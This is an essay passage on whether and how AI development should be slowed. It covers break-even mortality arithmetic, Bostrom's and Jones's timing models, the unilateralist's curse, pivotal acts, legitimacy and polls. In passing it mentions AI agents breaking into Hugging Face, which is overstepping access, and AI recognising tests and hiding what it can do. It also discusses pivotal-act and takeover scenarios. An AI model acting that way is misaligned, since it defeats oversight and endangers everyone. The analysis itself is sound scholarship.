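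The question set off a series of studies that led, 15 months later, to a presidential directive on computer security. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), is dated September 17. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) reports that members of Congress also saw clips of *WarGames* at hearings on a law against hacking.

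The film probably affected the timing of the directive more than its content. Willis Ware, an engineer at RAND, had warned in 1967 that networked computers were vulnerable, but few people had listened. When the screenwriters wondered whether their plot was realistic, Ware reassured them. The official who drafted the answer to Reagan had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA) and knew that it was already breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications. Reagan's question gave people like them an audience for what they had known for years.

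The consequences also kept changing. The directive put the NSA, a secretive agency with no authority to spy on Americans, in charge of securing private computers as well as the government's. Representative Jack Brooks objected, and Congress passed a law that overrode the directive.

Fiction can be just as influential when the experts disagree with it, so a story's influence on a president is poor evidence that it is right. A council that included the novelists Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle promoted a shield against nuclear missiles, and New America reports that Reagan used language from the council's papers in the 1983 speech that launched his Strategic Defense Initiative. The government spent billions of dollars on the program and got very little effective protection.

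Much less is known about how *AI 2027* has affected government. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it. In a May 2025 interview with the New York Times, Vance said he did not know whether the United States could pause AI if it became dangerous, and worried that China would carry on regardless, as the committee in the scenario does. No public record shows that reading it changed any of his decisions. But Kaplan's account of *WarGames* drew on interviews and on documents in Reagan's presidential library, and it appeared more than 30 years after the film, so the lack of such a record for *AI 2027* after a year and a half is weak evidence that it had no effect.

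Reagan's question was also easier to answer. Vessey needed only a week because people in the government already knew how to break into computers and could say so with confidence. If a president asked today whether a company's AI could secretly design a successor loyal to itself, some experts would say yes and others no, and none could point to a case where it had happened.

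## Whether slowing or speeding the transition is right

A president would have to decide what to do about AI even if experts disagreed about its danger, and waiting for a clearer answer would have a downside. If advanced AI could cure most diseases, delaying it would mean that some people die who would otherwise have lived. But if it could also kill everyone, rushing would make that more likely. Most moral arguments about timing start from this trade-off, but the people making them disagree about whose lives count and whether anyone may risk those lives.

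### A break-even calculation

Schumacher, Zheng and colleagues estimated that 60.1 million people died in 2023 (*Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries*, 2025). Ritchie and Mathieu give 63 million deaths for 2025, in a population of about 8.2 billion (*How many people die and how many are born each year?*, 2023, regularly updated).

Suppose AI would end all such deaths as soon as it arrived, unless it killed everyone instead. Delaying it by a year would allow about 60 million more deaths. Lowering the chance that it kills everyone by one percentage point would save 82 million lives on average. The delay would therefore save as many lives as it loses if it lowered that chance by about 0.73 percentage points (60 million / 8.2 billion).

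| What counts | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Lives, if AI ends all deaths | 0.73 |
| Lives, if AI prevents half of deaths | 0.37 |
| Lives, if AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.07 |
| Years of life, with ordinary lifespans | 0.55 |
| Years of life and ill health | 0.85 |
| Lives, including 10^16 future people | 0.0000006 |

Counting years of life lowers the threshold because the people who die in a given year are older than average. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* reports that early deaths in 2023 took away 1.81 billion years of life, or about 30 years per death, while the average living person has perhaps 40 years left. Illness took away the equivalent of another 990 million healthy years, which raises the threshold if AI would end illness too. If AI would let people live for many centuries,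 the threshold returns to about 0.73, because anyone who died during the delay or in a catastrophe would lose those centuries, whatever their age.

The last row uses Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of how many people could still live on Earth, which the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) uses in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. If those future people count, almost any reduction in risk justifies a year's delay.

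To break even, a year of safety work has to lower the risk by 0.73 percentage points, which is less than a twenty-fifth of a 20 percent starting risk but more than a third of a 2 percent one. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much risk a year of research removes. In his main scenario, a company that does safety research first and then resumes development lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent while reaching each milestone no more than a year late. That reduction is about 90 times the break-even amount. But his inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as they imply, no policy in his model can meet both his limit on monthly risk and his one-year limit on delay.

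### "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom gave the classic argument for putting safety ahead of speed in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". He starts with what looks like an argument for speed. If people could settle other star systems, every moment of delay wastes resources that could have supported good lives. If each of 10 trillion stars could support 10 billion people at a time, each living for a century, a one-second delay would forgo tens of trillions of lives.

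But extinction would forgo all of them. If a settled future lasted a billion years, a year's delay would lose a billionth of it, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth, so the cut is worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians, who want as much total wellbeing as possible, should maximise the chance that settlement eventually happens and worry much less about when. He coined the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay, but many people now use it for the loss from extinction, as the reference page *Astronomical waste* notes.

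The argument assumes that failing to create a happy person is a loss comparable to a death, that such losses add up without limit, and that future lives would be good on balance. Many people reject the first assumption. Häggström worries more about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers. On Bostrom's largest estimates of future lives, even an action with a one in 10^30 chance of ending civilisation would lose trillions of lives on average, and crossing a street may be more likely than that to end civilisation. He thinks AI is dangerous enough to people alive today to justify caution without such numbers.

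### Wealth and longer lives

AI might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk that would justify. In his example, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual risk of killing everyone. If each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls somewhat faster, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent.

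Longer lives justify much more risk than wealth does, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones finds that if AI also halved death rates, a one-off extinction risk of 25 to 30 percent could be acceptable even to quite cautious people. When he gives the future more weight, the figure can exceed 90 percent, which seems to contradict "Astronomical Waste".

The two models reach different results because they compare different choices. Jones compares using AI now with never using it, so refusing it denies longer lives to every later generation. In Bostrom's 2003 argument, a delay only postpones the benefits. Jones also notes that it may be best to wait until the risk is as low as possible.

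Discounting, which gives later benefits and harms less weight, can also favour speeding up the transition. At 3 percent a year, a disaster a century away counts about a twentieth as much as one today. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that, with discounting, quick gains may outweigh even certain extinction later. Many philosophers take that as a reason not to discount lives at all, since when a person is born seems no more morally relevant than where they live.

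### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that speed matters more to someone who cares only about existing people, because they could die before the benefits arrive. He works out that case in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, people would live another (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average if it is launched, which is more than 40 when x is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, x would have to be below 33 percent.

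This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while safety research lowers the risk. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400), and r the continuous rate at which the risk falls. Existing people live longest on average if the launch happens as soon as the risk is no higher than (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The table applies this formula.

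| Risk today | Best delay if risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Long delays make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace. Waiting achieves little if the research is very slow, and a short delay is enough if it is very fast.

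However, the death rate in this model is too high for short delays. An annual rate of 1/40 implies about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number, because a typical 30-year-old in the model is as likely to die this year as in 40 years' time. With today's rate of about 0.73 percent, the best delay for a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year grows from eight months to almost 12 years. That is somewhat too long, since the death rate of people alive now will rise as they age, but even a 1 percent rate gives a best delay of more than eight years. Someone who considers only people alive now could therefore favour a much longer delay than the basic model implies.

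In Bostrom's later models, discounting alone favours a later launch, and a large improvement in quality of life favours an earlier one. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach AGI quickly and pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says this does not by itself support any particular policy.

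### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses Bostrom of studying the case for haste first and leaving future generations for a later paper that AI might prevent anyone from reading. In his preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he planned to cover them but set the topic aside because of length, and that the work "might never get done".

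An analysis that counts only existing people can still consider more than how long and how well they live. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom measures welfare too crudely and ignores what people want, such as for their children to survive. In Bostrom's surgery analogy, a planner makes the decision that patients normally make for themselves.

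Bostrom answered that he would not endorse this view of ethics as the whole truth, but that it deserves some weight and is worth working out separately. He also argued that concern for family gives people reasons both to wait, so that their grandchildren will be safe, and to hurry, so that their parents will live. This is a better answer to the point about families than to the wish that humanity should continue, which gives no comparable reason to hurry. Other participants doubted that most people have such a wish, citing falling birth rates and weak climate policy. Those are poor evidence, because someone can decide against having children and still be appalled at the prospect of human extinction.

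Some outcomes could be worse than death. If a few people used AI to enslave everyone else, the victims might live for centuries in misery. If the bad outcome is as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the limit on acceptable risk in Bostrom's simplest model drops from 97 percent to about 49 percent.

Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait, but notes that progress has been slow so far. If AI short of superintelligence could speed up medical progress, people could have many of the benefits while they waited.

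### How a pause could raise the risk

A pause helps only if people use the time well. Gan distinguishes the danger of having today's models in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a more capable one. A pause postpones new training but prolongs exposure to existing models. If those models carried a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe each month, a six-month pause would add about three percentage points of risk. Research during the pause would have to reduce the risk from later models by more than that. If companies kept serving customers but did no safety research, the pause would increase the overall risk.

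In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that if any risky technology already exists, halting progress is not safe. Faster progress can bring protective inventions sooner and make people rich enough to pay for more safety, so some growth usually minimises the total risk. This is a strong objection to stopping all technology, but a weaker one to slowing AI alone, because the worry there is that AI will advance faster than the means of controlling it.

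Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would reach a different break-even rule by the same reasoning. As Bostrom summarises Damon Binder's 2021 post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, the best time to launch AGI is when another year of waiting would reduce the risk from AI by no more than that year's risk from everything else. If other threats carry a 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction, a year's delay needs to cut the risk from AI by only about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational.

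Rivals can use a pause to catch up. In the model from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader with a six-month advantage can pause alone for about 12 months before its rival overtakes it. This result barely changes if takeoff takes three years instead of 18 months, but it isn't independent evidence, because the model's settings already assume that catching up takes 12 months. If the rival is also more reckless, a longer pause could leave the decision to someone who would take a greater risk.

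Progress could also be explosive when a pause ends. If chipmakers keep working and computing power doubles every six months, developers will have 16 times as much after two years. But Gan calculates that a company starting a year late could follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. This growth could therefore make the restart safer, if an enforceable limit remained in place.

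Bostrom worries most that a pause might never end. He compares the people in charge, who could postpone the launch year after year, to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. "Astronomical Waste" implies that permanent stagnation would lose nearly as much as extinction. A pause that cut the risk of extinction by two percentage points but had a 3 percent chance of lasting forever would then do more harm than good. Someone who thought ordinary human life without superintelligence was good enough would consider permanent stagnation a much smaller loss.

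### Keeping the choice open

People who delay launching an advanced AI can still launch it later, but they may be unable to undo a launch. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of postponing an irreversible decision until more is known. Suppose there is an even chance that the risk of AI killing everyone is 1 percent or 39 percent, and that a year of tests would show which. Launching now would kill 1.64 billion people on average. If people instead test for a year, launch if the risk is low, and otherwise spend five more years reducing it to 5 percent before launching, the average toll would be about 460 million, including everyone who dies of other causes while waiting.

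A year's delay helps only if people learn something from it and are willing to act on what they learn. If the tests revealed nothing and the risk stayed the same, the delay would lead to deaths for no gain. Häggström thinks current tests may be close to useless, because a capable AI could recognise a test and hide what it can do. Delay also does irreversible harm, because people die during it.

Option value does not determine when to pause, either. Bostrom prefers a late pause because researchers would learn more from a finished system, and because a premature pause could make people less willing to pause again. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, so anyone who waits for the ideal moment may miss it. They think even a 10 percent chance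 of human extinction would justify stopping AI development worldwide. Who is right depends partly on whether AI capabilities increase suddenly or gradually.

### Cluelessness

All these calculations rely on guesses about the distant future. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that people can't judge their actions by their consequences because they can't know enough about the long-run effects. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Hitler. Almost any action changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, so the effects anyone can foresee are a tiny part of the total.

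One reply is that unknown effects cancel out on average. Sparing the woman could just as easily have led to a great doctor as to a tyrant, so the bandit should go by what he can foresee. In "Cluelessness" (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts this reply for many everyday choices, but not for cases of what she calls complex cluelessness, where there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them.

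Slowing AI could give researchers time to prevent a catastrophe, or it could help a dictatorship take the lead, and these possibilities don't seem to cancel out. If the evidence is compatible with anything from a fall of three percentage points in the risk of extinction to a rise of one, that range includes the break-even figure, at which delay does as much good as harm. We then can't use the calculation to decide whether to delay.

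Some philosophers reply that people still have to act, and should use their best guess even if it is arbitrary. Others think that when the range is this wide, neither choice is required. Still others concentrate on effects that are unusually likely to last. Extinction is permanent, so its effects don't fade, but this argument still requires judging whether a surviving humanity would have a good future. Lenman himself concluded that morality must rest on something other than total consequences. None of these replies makes carrying on the safe default, since people are just as clueless about its long-run effects.

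### Risking other people's lives

Häggström objects to the gamble itself. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carries a 1 percent chance of killing you and your family. Unlike the driver, AI companies risk everyone's life without asking permission, and the possible gains and losses are both vastly larger.

The first nuclear test, in 1945, is a partial precedent. Before the test, physicists on the Manhattan Project checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They judged it very unlikely but recommended further work, and the test went ahead without that work and without the public's knowledge.

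Nobody can live without imposing some risk on others, so the objection cannot apply to every risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction in return for continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model, because after 35 releases at 2 percent each, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

Consent is hard to apply to a whole population. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out that giving everyone a veto would stop almost every large project, while anything less leaves some people without a way to opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, from at least a solid majority of the world's people. A separate question is who would have the standing to give or enforce it.

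Different people face different odds, so a favourable average is not enough. In the simple case, someone who cares only about their own survival should accept a year's delay if it cuts the risk from AI by more than their chance of dying that year. That threshold is less than 0.1 percentage points for a healthy 20-year-old and may be around 10 for an 85-year-old. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, and that a society which gives priority to the worst off should hurry more. Even so, an early launch would impose a risk on the young mainly for the benefit of others. A fairer arrangement would at least guarantee everyone a share of the benefits, which no AI company can promise.

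### Whether slowing down and carrying on are alike

People who die of cancer during a pause haven't agreed to the pause either. If only outcomes matter, a death that goes unprevented because of a delay is as bad as a death that AI causes. Jones's model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies like the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's odds of dying are the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people feel the two are different. If a tenth of the population died, the survivors could still mourn them, have children and learn from the mistake.

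Most people also think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. By that standard, a company does worse by building a dangerous AI, which creates a new threat, than by declining to build one and leaving people exposed to disease. A government that forbids others to build it is harder to classify, because it stops a possible rescue. Few people would say that someone who blocked an ambulance had merely let the patient die. But this comparison counts much less against the government if the AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone.

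William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen raise a problem for anyone who puts much weight on this distinction. Even a short drive changes the traffic, and so eventually changes who is born and who dies in accidents. If the deaths an action causes count for more than the deaths it prevents, almost any action is wrong. A defender can limit the distinction to foreseeable harms. It would still cover a company that knowingly trains a system with a real chance of killing everyone, and a government that knows its ban will delay cures.

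The current pace of AI development is not preferable simply because it is current. In 2006, Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to check for bias toward the status quo. Someone who opposes slowing AI should ask whether speeding it up would be better, and vice versa. If both changes seem bad, they need a reason to think today's pace is about right. Companies largely set that pace by competing with one another, and competition gives no reason to expect a pace that balances the lives lost to delay against the risk that AI kills everyone.

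## Who may intervene, and by what means

Even if competition has made AI development too fast, that alone doesn't entitle everyone who thinks so to slow it down by whatever means they have. A hacker who wrecks a data centre might delay AI by as many months as a legislature that passes a speed limit, but most people would judge them very differently. The hacker answers to nobody, and many other people could do the same thing, including some who would be wrong about whether it helped.

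### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten groups could each take an irreversible step, such as publishing the weights of a powerful model. All ten want what is best for everyone. The step would do harm, but each group has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it good. If they decide separately, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. With 20 groups, it is about 64 percent.

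In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) compare this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the item is worth. The most optimistic group decides what happens, even if no group is selfish or biased and their average estimate is exactly right. In their model, each group's estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single group wrongly acts 16 percent of the time, and at least one of four groups does so about 50 percent of the time.

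The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one group can block something good. If ten countries must all ratify a beneficial treaty, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty fails about 40 percent of the time. AI development is vulnerable to both problems, because any leading company can push ahead alone and a single refusal may be enough to block an agreement to slow down. Honest mistakes therefore tend to make development faster than it should be.

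Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the groups share their evidence and reasoning, though this may be slow, and the information itself is sometimes dangerous to share. They also suggest that a group that can't consult the others can allow for the curse by asking what it would mean if everyone else had decided against acting. In one version of the model, each of four groups should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses that people who reason this way largely escape the problem.

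Groups can also keep their own opinions but let someone else decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". They could follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go. In the example with ten groups, a majority would approve the harmful step only about three times in a million.

### When deferring to the majority fails

That figure assumes the groups make their mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same flawed safety test, they will make the same mistake, and a vote won't help. Voting makes matters worse if most people are more likely to be wrong than right. With nine voters who each have a 60 percent chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 73 percent of the time.

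History also contains many admirable people who defied the majority. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with the same security clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape. It argues that punishment and the pressure to conform already hold people back too much.

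These cases damage the principle less than they seem to. Tubman defied a majority that excluded the people she rescued, and many people besides Ellsberg's colleagues had a stake in the war. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote, real or imagined, could include everyone affected. They also point out that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. One failure they mention is Thomas Austin's release of rabbits in Australia in 1859, on the theory that a few could do little harm.

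Whether someone should worry about the curse depends on what happens after they act. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher can safely pass it on, because years of trials will follow. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for new technologies, weakly regulated areas and rare disasters, and that future AI falls into all three categories. That is still largely true, although several governments have since passed AI laws.

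### Pivotal acts

The most ambitious unilateral intervention yet proposed is a pivotal act. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the case for one in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He assumes that AGI built with current techniques would almost certainly kill everyone, and that chips and knowledge of algorithms will keep spreading. He expects that two years after one group becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He therefore argues that the leading group would only postpone the disaster by refraining from building AGI, and that if it built a system too weak to be dangerous, someone else would build a stronger one.

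Yudkowsky concludes that the first group to control an AGI must, while the group has few or no rivals, use it to stop everyone else. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it to show roughly how much power the task would take. He thinks any act powerful enough to work would be unsafe. His argument allows one exception, a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software. He has since campaigned for an international ban.

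Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, replied in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He agrees that AGI could cause extinction, and that someone would eventually build an unsafe one if the world let them. But he denies that the first group to build AGI would have to stop the others by force. A company will probably develop other surprising capabilities long before it has AGI. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology.

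Critch also thinks that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. A company with such a plan has to hire people willing to attack other companies, which makes it hard for outsiders to trust the company and for its staff to trust one another. Rivals who hear of the plan will fear for their property and even their safety, so they will race harder and take more risks. If the company gets a powerful system, it will be under pressure to use the system before anyone can intervene. Critch would accept a means of disabling hardware in an emergency, provided AI developers were not the ones planning to build it.

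*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) proposes that many institutions work together to bring about a pivotal outcome. Several states and companies might each build part of a system that makes the internet more secure and shuts down computers running rogue AI. They could do this gradually.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments by asking who would run this system, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that Critch's plan sounded gentler only because it was vague. The objection is fair, since a shared process may also need force. But dozens of governments using force under agreed rules can check one another, a safeguard that is missing when a company acts alone.

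One reader of Critch's earlier post wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and thought the real disagreement was about whether anyone could persuade governments to act. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before anyone had built AGI, and the incident helped persuade Amodei to call for slower development, much as Critch's argument would predict. But governments have not imposed a speed limit. Chan and colleagues' warning about pre-emptive attacks also supports Critch's point about the danger of planning.

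### Companies that trust themselves more than their rivals

The same objection applies even to a company that has no plan to stop its competitors. The AI Futures Project suspects that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand the dangers of superintelligence and are going ahead anyway, perhaps because each considers himself the lesser evil. Each may sincerely believe this, but they can't all be right.

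Amodei has argued for such a company. He thinks the risk from AI depends on how people build it, so a careful company can lower the total risk by making other companies more careful. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in adopting the practice. He calls this a "race to the top." He acknowledges that a company has more influence when it leads the field, but that leading also speeds the field up.

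The simple model of the curse doesn't quite fit this case, because it assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it, while Anthropic argues that its own participation is better than someone else's. If several reckless companies are already building powerful AI, one more careful company might reduce the risk. But a company can overestimate its own carefulness, and commercial interest makes this more likely. If that interest raises every estimate by half a standard deviation, the chance that at least one of four groups wrongly acts rises from about 50 percent to 77 percent.

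A company could pass the test more convincingly by giving outsiders a veto. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely, but Anthropic would make that judgement itself. He does want the government to be able to block dangerous models, including Anthropic's, which counts in his favour. He also acknowledged the problem in a January essay, quoted by Axios, that ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments.

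Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf also doubts that evaluators working inside the company could restrain it. Bank supervisors are effective because governments require banks to admit them and can impose large fines. Karpf expects evaluators without that backing to end up more like Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the staff around them will eventually apply for jobs at the company.

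### What makes an intervention legitimate

People can be correct about AI without being entitled to impose their solution on everyone else. Political philosophers distinguish between a good decision and a legitimate one, which is made by people entitled to make it. The distinction is especially useful when people cannot agree on which decision is good.

Unanimous consent is unattainable, so the usual substitute is a decision by institutions that represent the people affected. This doesn't settle whose views should count. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to carry out a project may be skewed toward approval, because people who thought it was a bad idea will have stopped developing the ability. If only companies close to superintelligence could vote on whether to build it, everyone who had refused to work on it would have no say.

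An elected legislature has a better claim to decide than a company or a lone activist. It can bind people who disagree, partly because they can vote against it later. Amodei argues that society must have a say in how AI is used, and that slowing down would allow more time for public debate. This argument holds even if someone is unsure how dangerous AI is, but the extra time helps only if the legislature uses it to debate.

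Secrecy is a warning sign that an intervention may be wrong. In 1795 Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it could not succeed once its principle became public. A pivotal act fails this test because rivals who knew about it would try to prevent it. A waiting period passes because it works just as well when everyone knows the rule. Inspectors may still keep the date of a visit secret, as long as the law that allows surprise visits is public.

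It should also be possible to correct a mistaken intervention. A law can expire after two years unless legislators renew it, but nobody can quickly rebuild a bombed chip factory. Someone must also be accountable for the mistake. Courts can usually make a company pay for harm afterwards, but no company could compensate for a disaster that killed millions of people or caused human extinction. For the largest risks, accountability has to come beforehand, through inspectors and regulators who can stop a project.

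Few interventions would meet all these standards, and carrying on as before does not meet them all either. The leading companies say the technology they are developing could kill everyone, yet they do much of the work in secret and without the consent of the people at risk. The standards are therefore most useful for comparing the available options, including doing nothing.

### What polls can and can't authorise

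In an AP-NORC poll from late September 2026, 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said it was too fast. The poll had 2,140 respondents and an overall margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

The wording of the question doesn't seem to explain it either. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that asked about AI in different ways, and all five found more negative views than positive ones. In a Pew survey, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited, 9 percent more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle option.

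These results make it hard for companies to claim that they are racing on the public's behalf. They also give legislators a good reason to consider slowing AI down, but they don't show how it should be done. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) includes an interview with a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He and someone who fears extinction might want very different laws, even if both say AI is developing too fast.

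The question also didn't cover what people would give up for a slower pace. About half the respondents said it was highly important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a separate poll, found both worry about AI and high hopes for it. Someone who wants slower development in general may still oppose a delay that postpones a cancer treatment.

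In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent of Americans also said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well, more than chose either party. A poll doesn't give officials any power beyond what the law gives them, nor does it authorize private citizens to enforce the majority's opinion.

It is even weaker evidence about the rest of the world. The Americans who think AI is moving too fast make up about 2 percent of humanity, and they may be unusual. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about AI's future. People in poorer countries might lose more from a delay in new medicines, and they would share the danger if the technology went wrong, but they can't vote in American elections. The United States may regulate companies on its own territory without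 asking these people, but it can't claim to have their consent, whether it slows AI down or lets it continue.

### How governments and companies could abuse slowdown powers

A government could use its power to stop dangerous models against a harmless one whose owner has angered the president. American broadcasting, where stations need a federal licence, provides a precedent. In September 1972 President Nixon told aides that the Washington Post, which was investigating the Watergate break-in, would have trouble renewing the licences of its television stations. People with ties to him later challenged the licences of two of its stations in Florida. The company kept them, but the challenges were expensive and hurt its share price.

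AI regulators would have more room for this kind of abuse because experts disagree about how to measure the danger. Amodei wants officials to follow a well-defined administrative process whenever they decide to block a model, so that they can't make arbitrary judgements in secret. Lifland, who also supports the power to block models, thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable with today's methods of assessing risk.

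A company may also benefit from rules it helped write. Karpf complains that Amodei wants to require the whole industry to adopt testing that Anthropic already does, which would give Anthropic an advantage over its competitors. As an alternative, Karpf cites a suggestion by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could use its existing powers more aggressively. Those powers could help punish companies for the harm their products cause, but they would be less useful against a danger that arises inside a laboratory before the company sells anything.

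Simple rules leave less room for favouritism. A 60-day waiting period that applies to every leading developer is crude, but an official can't easily shorten it for a friend. A rule that lets companies proceed once an agency is satisfied with their safety evidence is more precise but gives the agency far more discretion. Governments could reduce the risk of favouritism by publishing their reasons, letting companies appeal to a court and making the powers expire. The rules should also cover the government's own projects. If the military could continue at full speed while every company waited, a slowdown would give the military the decisive advantage that many of the slowdown's supporters want to prevent.

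Leaving AI alone would not keep power dispersed either. The AI Futures Project warns that if companies manage to control superintelligence, a tiny group, or possibly one person, could be in charge of the world's only such systems for some months. Chan and colleagues argue more generally that checks on power work only while no one can vastly outthink everyone else. Both dangers are real. A court can strike down an unfair licensing decision, but it might have no way to restrain the owner of a superintelligence.

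### From persuasion to force

An intervention needs a stronger justification the more it coerces other people, the harder it is to undo, and the less anyone can hold the people behind it accountable.

| Means | What would justify it |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Honesty about the evidence and its limits |
| Refusing to do the work | A sincere belief that the work is wrong, and care not to create a new danger by leaving |
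| Whistleblowing | Good evidence of serious danger or wrongdoing, no safer channel that works, and no more disclosure than necessary |
| Law | A public mandate, clear rules and a right of appeal |
| Treaty | The agreement of the states it binds, a way to check compliance, and attention to the people it leaves out |
| Coercion between states | Strong evidence of grave danger, the failure of milder measures, broad international support and a low risk of war |
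| Private sabotage or violence | Near-certainty about the danger, no peaceful alternative, a realistic chance of success and some authority to act for others |

Refusing to work on AI needs little justification because it forces nothing on anyone, but one person's refusal rarely changes much. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, left after deciding he had overestimated the threat of a German bomb, and his colleagues finished the American bomb without him. Staff have more power when they act together, as OpenAI's did in 2023 to get Sam Altman reinstated, but they will lose that power as AI takes over their work.

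A whistleblower has to decide what to reveal as well as whether to reveal it. Ellsberg held back the volumes of the Pentagon Papers on diplomatic negotiations to avoid disrupting peace talks. By contrast, The Progressive magazine pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published the design in 1979, arguing that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of decisions about the weapons. An AI employee who tells a regulator that a company hid a failed safety test acts more like Ellsberg, whereas one who posts the model's weights online irreversibly gives everyone a dangerous capability.

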